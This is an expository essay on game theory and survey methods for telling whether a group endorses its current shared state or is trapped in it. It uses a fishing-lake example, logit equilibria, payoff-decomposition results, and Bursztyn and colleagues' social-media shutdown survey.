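p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2p − 1)))

At a precision of 4, this has three solutions, with p at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The middle one is unstable. If p drifts up to 0.51, the best noisy reply is 0.52, and the pair moves further towards A with each round of replies. At a precision of 2 or less, only the middle solution exists, and it is stable.

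*On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (2023) proves that this pattern is general. When noise is low, there is a stable logit equilibrium near every Nash equilibrium in which each person would strictly lose by switching. When noise is high enough, there is only one logit equilibrium, and the population ends up there.

People can get locked in to the option that pays less. Suppose a match on B now pays 1.5, while a match on A still pays 1. At a precision of 4, there is still a stable equilibrium in which people choose A about 98 percent of the time, and another in which almost everyone chooses B.

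A system that expects only one equilibrium needs a way to compute it. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes one standard method, which starts from a precision of zero, where everyone chooses at random, and follows the equilibrium as precision rises. In this example the path leads to B, so the system would predict that the true payoffs put almost everyone on B. If it then saw almost everyone on A, it would reject the true payoffs in favour of others that make A more attractive, and infer that people like the standard they are stuck with.

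The system can avoid this error by treating each person's choice as a reply to what the others are actually doing, instead of computing an equilibrium. Researchers can typically observe what the others are doing directly, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Villin and Dimitrakakis's best method treats choices this way, so their mistake about uniqueness does it little harm. The mistake matters more for their other method, which computes an equilibrium for every candidate reward.

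Treating choices as replies to other people's choices avoids inferring a false preference for A, but it gives little information about how much people value B. If 98 percent of people use A, matches on B are so rare that their value hardly affects anyone's choice. At a precision of 4, payoffs of 1.01 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B fit the data almost exactly as well as payoffs of 1.09 and 5.

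Multiple equilibria also make it hard to predict what people will do next. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies learners who sometimes try options that look worse. It proves that a tiny change in how much the learners explore can make an equilibrium disappear, and that where the learners end up depends on their history.

Suppose the people in the example start experimenting more, and their precision falls from 4 to 2.5. The equilibrium on A disappears and they move to B. When their precision returns to 4, they stay on B. So two towns with the same payoffs and precision could use different standards because one of them once went through a period of experimentation. But Leonardos and Piliouras also construct games in which exploration makes everyone worse off.

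There is still no general rule for which logit equilibrium a group will reach. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives a rule for a different model of errors and a narrow class of coordination games, but leaves the logit case open.

Errors can also destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose the buyer again offers each fisher a premium of 3 if all ten fish lightly. Without errors, all ten fishing lightly is an equilibrium, but each fisher is only 1 better off than if they fished hard. At a precision of 1.74, a fisher who would gain 1 by fishing lightly does so only 85 percent of the time. The chance that nine neighbours all do so is about 23 percent, so the premium is worth about 0.7 on average, less than the 2 a fisher gains by fishing hard. Fishers therefore switch to fishing hard, and only the bad equilibrium remains. A meeting that persuaded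 all ten to fish lightly would fail unless it also made them less prone to error.

### Signs that a game model is wrong

A good fit to one game is weak evidence for a model. Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game if the errors can take different forms for different actions. The logit formula is stricter, but they note that it may still rule out little in a symmetric game with two options. On the lake, it can fit any share of hard fishing between 50 and 100 percent.

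Several kinds of evidence should make us doubt a model:

- Most people choose an option that the model rates as worse. Goeree and colleagues point out that this can't happen in a two-option game if errors are equally likely to favour either option. If most fishers eased off, for example, the payoffs in the model would have to be wrong.
- People's choices fall where the model has no equilibrium. *M Equilibrium* (2018) reports an experiment with a three-option game in which 62 percent of choices fell in a region that no logit equilibrium can reach.
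- The estimated precision changes when the payoffs change. A fine of 1 for high effort should reduce the gap on the lake from 2 to 1, and hard fishing from 97 to 85 percent. If it falls only to 90 percent, the estimated precision rises from 1.74 to about 2.2.
- People favour an option for reasons unrelated to its payoff. In an experiment by Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, participants tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen.
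- Similar groups facing the same payoffs settle on different standards. A model with only one equilibrium would have to explain this by a difference in taste, when it may be a difference in history.

A shift in estimated precision doesn't always mean that people have changed. If half the fishers never slip and the other half fish hard 94 percent of the time, the overall share of hard fishing is 97 percent. With the fine, the first half still never slip and the second half fall to about 80 percent, so the overall share is 90 percent. *Homogeneity Bias* warns that if a model treats varied people as identical, its estimate of their precision will differ from game to game.

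Hoelzemann and colleagues show how much these background assumptions matter. They simulated players who followed a quantal response equilibrium, which the test should have wrongly rejected 5 percent of the time. When the test assumed the wrong tastes or the wrong kind of errors, it could reject the equilibrium more than 90 percent of the time. In their experiment with real people, the test rejected it for 70 percent of participants under the usual assumptions and for 30 percent under more flexible ones. If a model of the lake fails, it therefore makes sense to relax its assumptions about errors and tastes before concluding that the fishers don't respond to incentives.

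## What behaviour cannot reveal about endorsement

A game model can fit every choice the fishers make and still leave open whether their lake is a trap. Compare the original lake with another one, where an invasive fish damages nets. A boat at high effort catches invaders that would have damaged its neighbours' nets. Each neighbour who fishes hard therefore adds 2 to a fisher's payoff as well as taking away 1. With k again standing for the number of other fishers at high effort, the two lakes compare like this:

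| | Original lake | Invaded lake |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10 − k | 10 + k |
| High effort | 12 − k | 12 + k |
| Gain from choosing high effort | 2 | 2 |
| Each fisher's payoff if all fish hard | 3 | 21 |
| Each fisher's payoff if all fish lightly | 10 | 10 |
| Verdict on everyone fishing hard | Trap | Endorsed |

Everyone fishes hard on both lakes. On the invaded lake, no fisher can get more than 21, so everyone fishing hard is each fisher's favourite outcome. On the original lake, all ten would be better off if they all fished lightly. The fishing alone doesn't show which lake is which, though a biologist who knew about the invasive fish could guess.

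### Why the extra term cancels

The lakes differ only in the nonstrategic term, the part of a fisher's payoff that depends only on what the others do. To see why this term has no effect on behaviour, let u(a, o) be a fisher's payoff from action a when the others do o, and add any amount W(o) that depends only on o.

1. The gain from choosing action a over action b is now [u(a, o) + W(o)] − [u(b, o) + W(o)], which equals u(a, o) − u(b, o). W has cancelled.
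2. The best reply to o depends only on these gains, so it stays the same. If the fisher is unsure what the others will do, W has the same average whichever action the fisher takes, and it cancels again.
3. Since every best reply stays the same, so does every Nash equilibrium.
4. In the logit formula, the probability of each action depends only on these gains, so people also slip just as often as before.

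In the collective comparison, the others' actions change along with the fisher's own. The gain from everyone easing off is

u(low, others low) − u(high, others high) + W(others low) − W(others high)

The two values of W can differ, so we can give this gain any size and either sign by choosing W.

For example, let W be c × k. Each fisher then gets 3 + 9c if everyone fishes hard and 10 if everyone fishes lightly, so the fishers endorse the present state once c is above 7/9. At c = 0.8, each neighbour who fishes hard still lowers a fisher's payoff by 0.2, but nine such losses total 1.8, which is less than the 2 gained by fishing hard. A system therefore cannot infer that the fishers are in a trap just from the fact that they harm one another.

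### From trap to endorsed state in almost any game

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, isolate the nonstrategic term by averaging a player's payoffs over that player's own actions, separately for each combination of the others' actions. On the original lake the average is 11 − k, which leaves a remainder of −1 for low effort and +1 for high effort. On the invaded lake the average is 11 + k, but the remainder, which is all that behaviour can reveal, is the same.

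The remainder can be split into a part that works like a shared goal and a part that works like a conflict. On the lake, the conflict part is zero, so the fishers behave exactly like a team whose members all want as many boats as possible to fish hard, even though on the original lake they would all be better off if none did.

They then prove that changing only the nonstrategic term can make a game's equilibria exactly the same as its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those that allow no Pareto improvement. We can follow the proof's two steps on the original lake.

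First, whenever the others are playing their part in an equilibrium, we subtract the player's equilibrium payoff from each of the player's possible payoffs. When k is 9, this takes 3 off both payoffs, leaving 0 for high effort and −2 for low effort. Every equilibrium now pays everyone 0, and nobody can get more than 0 by being the only one to deviate.

Second, for every other combination of the others' actions, we subtract enough to make all the player's payoffs negative. Subtracting 13 when k is below 9 leaves −1 − k for high effort and −3 − k for low effort. Each player now gets −3 if everyone fishes lightly and 0 if everyone fishes hard. In general, no outcome outside equilibrium gives anyone more than 0. Such an outcome also can't give everyone exactly 0, because somebody could then gain by switching and end up above 0, which the construction rules out. So moving from any such outcome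 to an equilibrium is a Pareto improvement.

The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises, so it applies only to games with at least one such equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none, although some of its outcomes must be Pareto optimal.

The trick also works in reverse. Suppose each person is assigned an action other than their current one, and gets a large payoff bonus whenever all the others take their assigned actions. Everyone would now gain from switching together, but nobody has a new reason to switch alone. Behaviour in a one-shot game therefore can neither establish a trap nor rule one out.

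Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that among transformations that act on each player's payoffs one outcome at a time, only positive affine ones preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. These multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add a shift, such as the 2k above, but only the shift matters for endorsement.

The size of the nonstrategic term is not meaningful in itself. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decomposition of Games* that it changes if the same action is listed twice. If we listed "fish hard with the red net" and "fish hard with the blue net" separately, the average on the original lake would rise from 11 − k to about 11.3 − k, although the lake itself would be no different.

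### Passive and active observation

Someone who only watches may not even learn how people would respond to a change. Suppose all ten boats fish hard every season, and we want to know whether the buyer's premium of 3, paid only when everyone fishes lightly, would be enough to make fishers keep an agreement to do so. While the other nine fish hard, no fisher can earn the premium, so each behaves the same way with or without it, and watching more seasons would not help. To find out, we could pay nine of them to fish lightly and see what the tenth does.

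In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove a general version of this point. In their model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, usually but not always in the best way. They show that in some games, a leader who watches responses to only one fixed policy remains at risk of choosing badly, however many responses they see. This is because two different sets of follower preferences can produce the same response to that policy but different responses to others.

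They propose that the leader deliberately vary the policy, choosing the most informative variations. The leader's expected loss then falls roughly inversely with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations about halve it. They tested the method in a simulated wildlife reserve where rangers have to anticipate poachers. Rangers who never change their patrols might not learn whether poachers avoid the river because it has few animals or because it has many rangers.

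Active observation still misses the nonstrategic term. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give the observer even more power: a "principal", such as a regulator, can send people signals and pay them according to what they do. The people needn't be in equilibrium, as long as in the long run they do about as well as they would have with any single fixed action. The principal keeps adjusting the payments until they cancel out the differences between a person's options, which reveals those differences.

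On either lake, the regulator would find that a subsidy of 2 for low effort makes a fisher indifferent. Zhang and colleagues accept that no behaviour can reveal W, but consider what behaviour does reveal "sufficient for most practical purposes", including steering people towards an outcome the principal wants. If the regulator raises the subsidy slightly above 2, everyone on both lakes switches to low effort. Counting the subsidy, each fisher on the original lake gains about 9 and each fisher on the invaded lake loses about 9, but the regulator cannot tell from their behaviour which group it is helping.

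### Filling the gap with an assumption

A system can infer more by making assumptions about what people care about. If fishers care only about their catch and their working hours, the system can infer from their choices how many fish an hour is worth to them. It can then use biology to work out how many fish each of them loses to the neighbours. This method would correctly identify a trap on the original lake, but it would give the wrong verdict on the invaded lake if the system overlooked the damage to nets.

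Auction researchers make an assumption of this kind. Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, use bids to limit how inefficient an auction can be, without working out what the item is worth to each bidder. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, we first find the average highest rival bid that each bidder faces. Dividing the largest of these averages by the average winning bid gives a ratio μ. The best possible total value is then at most

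μ / (1 − e^(−μ))

times the value that the auction achieves. The ratio μ is never above 1, so the bound is never above about 1.58. If the data show that μ is 0.5, the bound falls to about 1.27.

The proof assumes that no bidder can gain by bidding differently. A bidder who values the item highly but often loses to low bids could have won cheaply by bidding more. So either bidders who value the item highly are already doing well, or their rivals bid high and the seller collects a lot of money. Hoy and colleagues applied the method to search advertising auctions and got much tighter bounds than worst-case theory gives.

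This is consistent with the cancellation result, because the formula there for a bidder's payoff includes only the value of what the bidder wins minus the payment. Suppose bidders also lost something for every dollar their rivals bid, perhaps because high bids attracted new competitors to the market. They would bid exactly as before, but the bound would no longer describe their welfare.

The bound also counts the seller's revenue as part of the total. If two bidders each value an item at 10 and both bid 10, the auction is fully efficient but neither gains anything. Both would prefer to bid 1 and toss a coin for the item. An efficient auction can therefore be a trap for the bidders if they have some way to collude.

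### When today's choice changes what others do tomorrow

The cancellation depends on the others' actions staying fixed when one person changes theirs, but over several seasons the others may respond. Suppose three neighbours will fish hard next season only if they see a particular fisher do so now, and the fisher values next season at 0.9 of this one. If the fisher looks one season ahead, high effort is worth 2 − 0.9 × 3, or −0.7, on the original lake and 2 + 0.9 × 3, or 4.7, on the invaded lake. The fisher therefore eases off on the original lake but keeps fishing hard on the invaded one, so behaviour now differs between the two.

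In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much an observer can learn this way. They assume that the observer knows how much people value the future and how their random errors are distributed, and that payoffs stay the same across all the situations in the data. Under these assumptions, the data must vary in two respects.

The first is how the world responds to actions. Suppose being in a state adds a bonus to a person's payoff, but each action subtracts the expected bonus of the next state, discounted for the delay. The bonuses and deductions cancel out over time, so people make the same choices. An observer who puts no restrictions on the payoffs can detect these bonuses and deductions only by also observing people where the world responds differently to actions, such as at a lake where fish recover faster.

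The data must also include different behaviour by the other players, because an observer can learn only an average over what they might do from a single pattern. If each neighbour who fishes hard changes a fisher's payoff by the same amount, three different patterns are enough. If the payoff can depend in any way on which of the nine neighbours fish hard, the observer needs at least 513 patterns.

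With enough variation, the observer can recover the payoffs, including the nonstrategic term, up to one constant, so absolute welfare remains unknown. Adding 1 to a fisher's payoff in every season, whatever happens, raises the fisher's lifetime welfare by 10 if each season counts for 0.9 of the one before, but it changes no choices. The constant cancels when we compare everyone fishing hard with everyone fishing lightly, so the observer can still judge which is better. But it would matter if the alternative were for everyone to give up fishing, since the game doesn't include life away from the lake.

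In practice, the variation may be too small to be useful. If the chance that a rival acts is 0.500 in one place, 0.501 in another and 0.502 in a third, the three patterns are technically distinct but almost impossible to tell apart. Liu and Lin prove that if the patterns become ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival's action, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals acting together.

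Data on American Airlines and its rival Southwest illustrate this, with 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 US routes from 2016 to 2019. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the observations, so the data contain little information about how American behaves without it. Even for the most easily measured part of American's payoff that depends on Southwest, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale. American's whole observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units on that scale, and narrowing the range to that width would take about 35 times as much information. The data could not rule out that Southwest's presence made no difference to American's payoff.

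A trap is likely to produce data of this kind. If all ten boats fish hard every season, there is no variation to learn from. A system could learn more from a season when some boats were under repair, provided the others' payoffs stayed the same.

### Votes, treaties and moves

People reveal how they want others to act when their own choice can change what others do, as it can in a vote. Suppose the ten fishers vote on a binding rule of low effort, and one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Each fisher has a one in ten chance of choosing for everybody, so those on the original lake vote for the rule and those on the invaded lake vote against it. Majority voting gives weaker evidence because a ballot matters only if the others are closely divided, so a fisher who wants the rule but expects it to fail anyway loses nothing by voting against it.

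A treaty that takes effect only when all ten fishers have signed works similarly. On the original lake, a fisher loses nothing by signing and gains 7 if the rest sign too. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the fisher may doubt that anyone will enforce the treaty. Bursztyn and colleagues also let one person's answer affect everyone when they offered to switch TikTok off for a whole campus.

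People can also change their neighbours by moving. Suppose there is a similar lake nearby where nine people fish lightly. A newcomer who fished hard there would get 12. Someone from the original lake would gain 9 by moving, and someone already on the second lake would lose 9. If many people leave for lightly fished lakes and then fish just as hard as before, they probably disliked their neighbours' fishing and not their own. Staying put is weaker evidence of endorsement, since moving may cost more than 9 or mean leaving family behind.

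Altruistic people's behaviour provides evidence of what they endorse, even without a vote. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, a fisher with an altruism level of 1 gains 2 − 1 = 1 from high effort on the original lake, where it harms each neighbour by 1, and 2 + 1 = 3 on the invaded lake, where it helps each neighbour by 1. At a precision of 1.74, the fisher would choose high effort 85 percent of the time on the original lake and over 99 percent of the time on the invaded one. But the system would need to know how altruistic the fisher was to use this evidence.

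### Telling joint choices from separate ones

Another approach is to vary the available options and ask whether people seem to choose together or separately. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, considers what two people would do under every possible restriction on their actions. Their behaviour fits separate choice if some preferences would make the chosen outcomes exactly the Nash equilibria under every restriction, and joint choice if some preferences would make them exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. He proves that when the pair settle on one outcome under each restriction, any behaviour that fits separate choice also fits joint choice.

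Suppose two people share a pond and each fishes hard whenever the rules allow it. They may be caught in a social dilemma, but they would also behave this way if they were choosing together and both wanted the pond fished as hard as possible, as on the invaded lake. Even complete data on their behaviour under every restriction could not rule out the second explanation.

Some behaviour fits joint choice but not separate choice. Suppose each person fishes hard when the rules force the other to, but both always fish lightly when both are free. If they were choosing separately, both fishing hard would also be an equilibrium when they were free, so under Sprumont's test it would have to appear among the chosen outcomes. Its absence suggests that they are coordinating on the better outcome. These tests can therefore sometimes provide evidence of cooperation, but they can't show that a pair is trapped.

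Assuming that people cooperate leaves a similar gap in what their behaviour can reveal. Vermeulen studies households whose members always divide spending Pareto-efficiently, and finds that no finite set of purchases can show whether one member's consumption helps or harms another.

### Observing results as well as choices

A system may have records of both what people chose and how well they did. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who delegate their decisions to AI agents, which then interact on their behalf. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road, and both passengers lose out if the cars pick the same one.

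Sourbut and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from a sample of outcomes and the payoffs to every person and agent. The observer can fairly easily tell how similar the parties' preferences are by comparing these payoffs. Measuring how well the agents cooperate is much harder, because it requires comparing what they achieved with what they could have achieved, and the agents may never produce the better outcome. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Even then, they get only an upper limit on the agents' ability to cooperate, which is the lowest total payoff seen when the agents act together divided by the highest.

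If ten agents ran the boats on the original lake and always fished hard, the total would be 30 every season and the ratio would be 1, which is consistent with perfect cooperation. An observer with payoff records could at least tell the two lakes apart, since each owner gets 3 on the original lake and 21 on the other. But to learn that 3 is a bad result, the observer would also need a record of what happens when everyone fishes lightly.

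## Asking people about the collective alternative

People may know whether they would like everyone to change, even when nobody has a record of what happens when everyone does. A fisher on either the original or the invaded lake would want a payment of 2 to fish less alone. But if all ten fished less together, a fisher on the original lake would pay up to 7 for it, while one on the invaded lake would want 11 in compensation. Asking fishers about both cases can therefore distinguish lakes that look identical to someone watching the boats.

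### Hockey helmets

Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) gives the classic example. Hockey players kept playing without helmets even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was "foolish not to wear a helmet", but that he went without one because the others did. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

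The players gave several reasons for not wearing helmets, which correspond to different games. Some believed that a helmet would make them play worse. If so, a player would gain an edge by taking his off even when everyone else wore one, which makes this a social dilemma. Others feared ridicule, which would probably stop once everyone wore a helmet, so for them it was closer to a coordination game. To tell these games apart, we would also have to ask players whether they would wear a helmet if all the others already did.

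Schelling also noticed that a rule can change what an action means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks this of a baseball player whose league requires one. People may therefore value the same joint outcome differently depending on how it comes about, so a good question has to specify how it would come about.

It also helps if the answers have consequences. Another Bruins player, Don Awrey, announced after Green's injury that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarks that Boston television viewers knew he didn't.

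### Two measures of what a product is worth

Bursztyn and colleagues, whose TikTok experiment appeared briefly at the start, turned the two comparisons into amounts of money. Let u(1, X) be what a product is worth to someone who uses it when a fraction X of other people do, and let u(0, X) be how well off the same person would be without it. They set u(0, 0), life when nobody uses the product, to zero. If the price is p, the two measures are:

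- individual surplus: u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)
- market surplus: u(1, X) − p

Individual surplus measures the unilateral comparison, and market surplus measures the collective one, since a world without the product counts as zero. They differ by u(0, X), the utility of a non-user surrounded by users. Economists usually assume this is zero, which makes the two measures equal.

Suppose that, compared with a world without a free platform, being on it is worth −10 to a student and being the only one off it is worth −40. The student's individual surplus is 30, so the student stays, but the market surplus is −10. This is a product market trap. It can arise only if u(0, X), the value of being off the platform while others use it, is negative. Otherwise, anyone worse off on the platform than in a world without it would leave.

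Answers to the collective question also include nonstrategic terms. If other people's use made the student worse off by a further 5, whether or not the student was also a user, individual surplus would still be 30, but market surplus would fall to −15.

### What students said about TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to make these comparisons in the summer of 2023. After a practice round about a ride-hailing app, users answered three questions about a four-week break.

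The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while other students kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was higher than the student's price, the student would deactivate and receive the offer. Overstating the price could mean missing an acceptable offer, and understating it could mean having to accept one that was too low.

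Next, they gave their price for deactivating when the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to do so too.

Finally, they chose between deactivating every participant's account, including their own, and leaving everything as it was. This first choice involved no money. Further choices established how much they would pay for their preferred option, or would need to be paid to give it up. One student, drawn at random, would decide for everyone, and the others would receive just enough money to make up for losing their accounts. This compensation was meant to let students answer for themselves without worrying about the others. If the student who had chosen a shutdown went back to the platform, the shutdown would end for everyone and that student would receive nothing.

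Some students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which served as a control. The average answers were:

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the final sample | 371 | 235 | 272 |
| Quitting alone | Want $55 | Want $47 | Want $49 |
| Quitting when the others are asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 | Want $41 |
| Everyone quitting | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 | Want $17 |

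Some 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence, meaning that they chose the shutdown when no money was involved. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83 and 56 percent did so, though the Instagram sample had only 25 non-users. (Earlier drafts gave $59 and $28 for TikTok instead of $55 and $24, and the old figures still circulate, for example in Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users*.)

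By subtraction, the average TikTok user valued being left out at about −$79, and the average Instagram user at −$53. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. On Instagram, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out, as did 40 percent on TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. But addiction alone doesn't explain why someone would want money to quit by themselves but pay for everyone to quit, unless quitting is easier when others quit too.

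The answers also help show what kind of trap this is. In a pure coordination game, users would leave willingly once the others had gone. Yet about 70 percent still wanted to be paid to leave when the researchers had asked the others to quit. This looks more like a social dilemma, so Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that helping students coordinate would be enough. The evidence is imperfect because people outside the university would have stayed on the platform and some participants might have refused to leave.

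In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 percent of people who owned luxury brands said they would prefer a world without those brands, as did 69 percent of those who owned none. Among iPhone owners, 91 percent wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, but only 8 percent wanted a world without iPhones. The trap, if there is one, may be the pace of new releases and not the phone itself. Respondents had no money at stake, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that some may have been thinking of the environment when they answered.

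### How far the objections go

Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused may have liked the platforms more. The researchers asked the Instagram users who refused whether they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 39 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed to join. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent overall, so self-selection explains only part of the result.

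Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and it never took place. Students asked about Instagram and Maps put the chance of reaching that target at about 45 percent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no less negative about Instagram. This is reassuring, but each student had only a tiny chance of being the one to decide, so a careless answer was very unlikely to have any consequences.

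Some students may have wanted to punish technology companies, or may have liked the idea of a campus without phones. The Maps control was meant to test for this. Its users wanted to be paid $17 on average to accept a joint shutdown, so the question doesn't automatically produce negative answers. But users still valued Maps $32 less when everyone would quit than when they would quit alone, even though few people feel left out because others have a navigation app. The drop for Instagram was $53.

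The result depends heavily on how that $32 is treated. If it came entirely from the way the collective question was asked, and affected every app equally, then after correction everyone quitting would be a loss of about $8 for the average TikTok user and $26 for the average Instagram user. The average user would then not be in a trap, although many individual users still would be. This correction is probably too large, because a student who dislikes other people staring at their phones has a real preference about the shared state, even if it has nothing to do with missing out. The control therefore gives good evidence that being left out matters more on Instagram than on Maps, and weaker evidence that the average user would be better off without TikTok or Instagram.

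The Instagram average is uncertain even without this correction. The answers varied so much that its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −$20 to +$7. The median user placed a positive value on Instagram's existence. The TikTok average is clearly below zero.

The amounts people give can depend on whether they are asked what they would pay or what they would demand. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports that Facebook users in a national survey would pay a median of $5 a month to use the platform but would want $99 to give it up. He suspects that some low answers are protests against paying for something that has always been free. The $55 for TikTok is what people demand and the $24 is what they would pay, so we should be wary of comparing their sizes. But this bias probably makes a trap harder to find. In the collective question, people who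 like TikTok say what they would demand for losing it, which tends to be high, and people who dislike it say what they would pay to be rid of it, which tends to be low.

The length and reach of the change also matter. Although 60 percent of TikTok users chose a four-week shutdown on campus, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Maps, a quarter ranked everyone quitting above the other options, but only 5 percent preferred a world without such apps. Some people seem to want a break from an app without wanting it gone for good. For Instagram the difference went the other way, with 46 percent choosing the shutdown and 57 percent preferring a world without it. A system considering a permanent change should therefore ask people about a permanent one.

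Finally, the sample was narrow, and 72 percent of the users were women. Bursztyn and colleagues chose college students because they are heavy users whose friends are often on the same campus, and these traits also make students more likely than most people to feel left out. The sample provides little basis for applying the dollar figures to older adults.

### Follow-ups and real restrictions

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest follow-ups come from overlapping groups of researchers. Some of these researchers also have a financial interest because they founded or advised Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

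In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to parents of teenagers. Parents said how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to an AI model for their child, and the amount rose by more than 60 percent when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 percent. The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later did worse on tests without it. The information hardly changed what parents would pay, but it raised the share who preferred a world where no students could use AI from 44 to 57 percent.

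The warning changed what many parents wanted for everyone, but someone looking only at subscription records would have concluded that it had no effect. Still, the question about a ban didn't involve money, and parents may have had several motives. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that only 20 percent of those who supported a ban but let their own child use AI mentioned a fear of falling behind.

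In January 2025, a US law was about to impose a real collective restriction by banning TikTok. In the days before the Supreme Court hearing, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app. Users gave one answer assuming a nationwide TikTok ban and another assuming that they alone gave up TikTok. For Snapchat, the share who valued it more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 15.5 percentage points. The difference was 16 points for YouTube and 25 for Instagram. Losing TikTok along with everyone else therefore differs from losing it alone, partly because friends move to other apps too. The researchers didn't ask whether users wanted the ban, and TikTok was offline for only about 14 hours.

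The same researchers followed more than 800 University of Chicago students who jointly limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies of people who quit alone, between 9 and 41 percent of the time they cut went to other apps. The study had no randomised control group, so the difference may have other causes. But if the figure is roughly right, students who imagine a campus without TikTok may overestimate how much free time they would gain.

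People can misjudge an alternative they have never tried, and even trying it may not change their answers much. Sunstein describes an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which people who left Facebook for a month became happier and less anxious. They still wanted a median of $86 to stay off for another month, compared with $100 before the break. They may have valued things that measures of happiness miss, such as news or contact with relatives. They also left alone, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have wanted if their friends had left too.

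### A procedure for asking

The following procedure adapts the experiment to other shared states and tries to avoid its main weaknesses:

1. Describe the joint alternative in full: who would change, for how long, who would enforce it, what it would cost and what people could do instead. The fishers, for example, need to know the price of the patrol.
2. Practise on an unrelated item and check that people understand how their answers affect what they get.
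3. Ask what payment they would need to change alone while everyone else carries on.
4. Ask what payment they would need if everyone else had already changed.
5. Ask whether they would rather everyone changed or nobody did, with no money involved. Then find out how much they would pay for their choice, or would need to be paid to give it up.
6. Ask a separate, randomly chosen group the same questions about a control item that resembles the real one but shouldn't harm people who go without it.
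7. If possible, try the joint change for a short time and ask again.

Step 4 should come before step 5. In the experiment, the payments to other students in a joint shutdown depended on what they had asked for in the previous question, so anyone who knew this in advance could have asked for more. Earlier answers can also influence later ones. To check for this, we could give some people only the collective question and compare their answers with everyone else's.

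Each answer should have a real chance of taking effect. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that they may have come close to deception by suggesting that a mass deactivation was likely. An institution that asks such questions regularly can't rely on similar wording, because people would soon learn that nothing happens. It would do better to offer a joint change that it can deliver, such as a week of reduced fishing in one harbour. Where even this is impossible, unpaid questions are still useful. In the experiment, the unpaid answers correlated strongly with the paid ones, although the percentages differed.

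For someone who currently goes along with everyone else, we can read the answers as follows:

| Changing alone | Changing once everyone else has | Everyone changing | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants payment | Wants payment | Prefers it | Trap (social dilemma) |
| Wants payment | Would do it unpaid | Prefers it | Trap (coordination game) |
| Wants payment | Either answer | Opposes it | Endorses the present state |
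| Would do it unpaid | Either answer | Prefers it | Held back by habit or lack of information, not by other people |
| Would do it unpaid | Either answer | Opposes it | Benefits from what others do, or misunderstood |

On the original lake, a fisher would want to be paid 2 to ease off alone, would still want 2 after the others had eased off, and would pay 7 for everyone to do so. With the buyer's premium on offer, the same fisher would ease off unpaid once the others had, and would pay 10 for the joint change. On the invaded lake, a fisher would want to be paid 2 to ease off alone, 2 after the others had eased off, and 11 for everyone to do so. These answers depend on what people believe about the alternative and one another, and those beliefs may be wrong.

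The control item helps to interpret weak results. If about the same share of people favour a joint change for the control as for the real item, the answers are poor evidence of a trap. The size of the fall from the individual value to the collective value is also informative, as it was for Maps.

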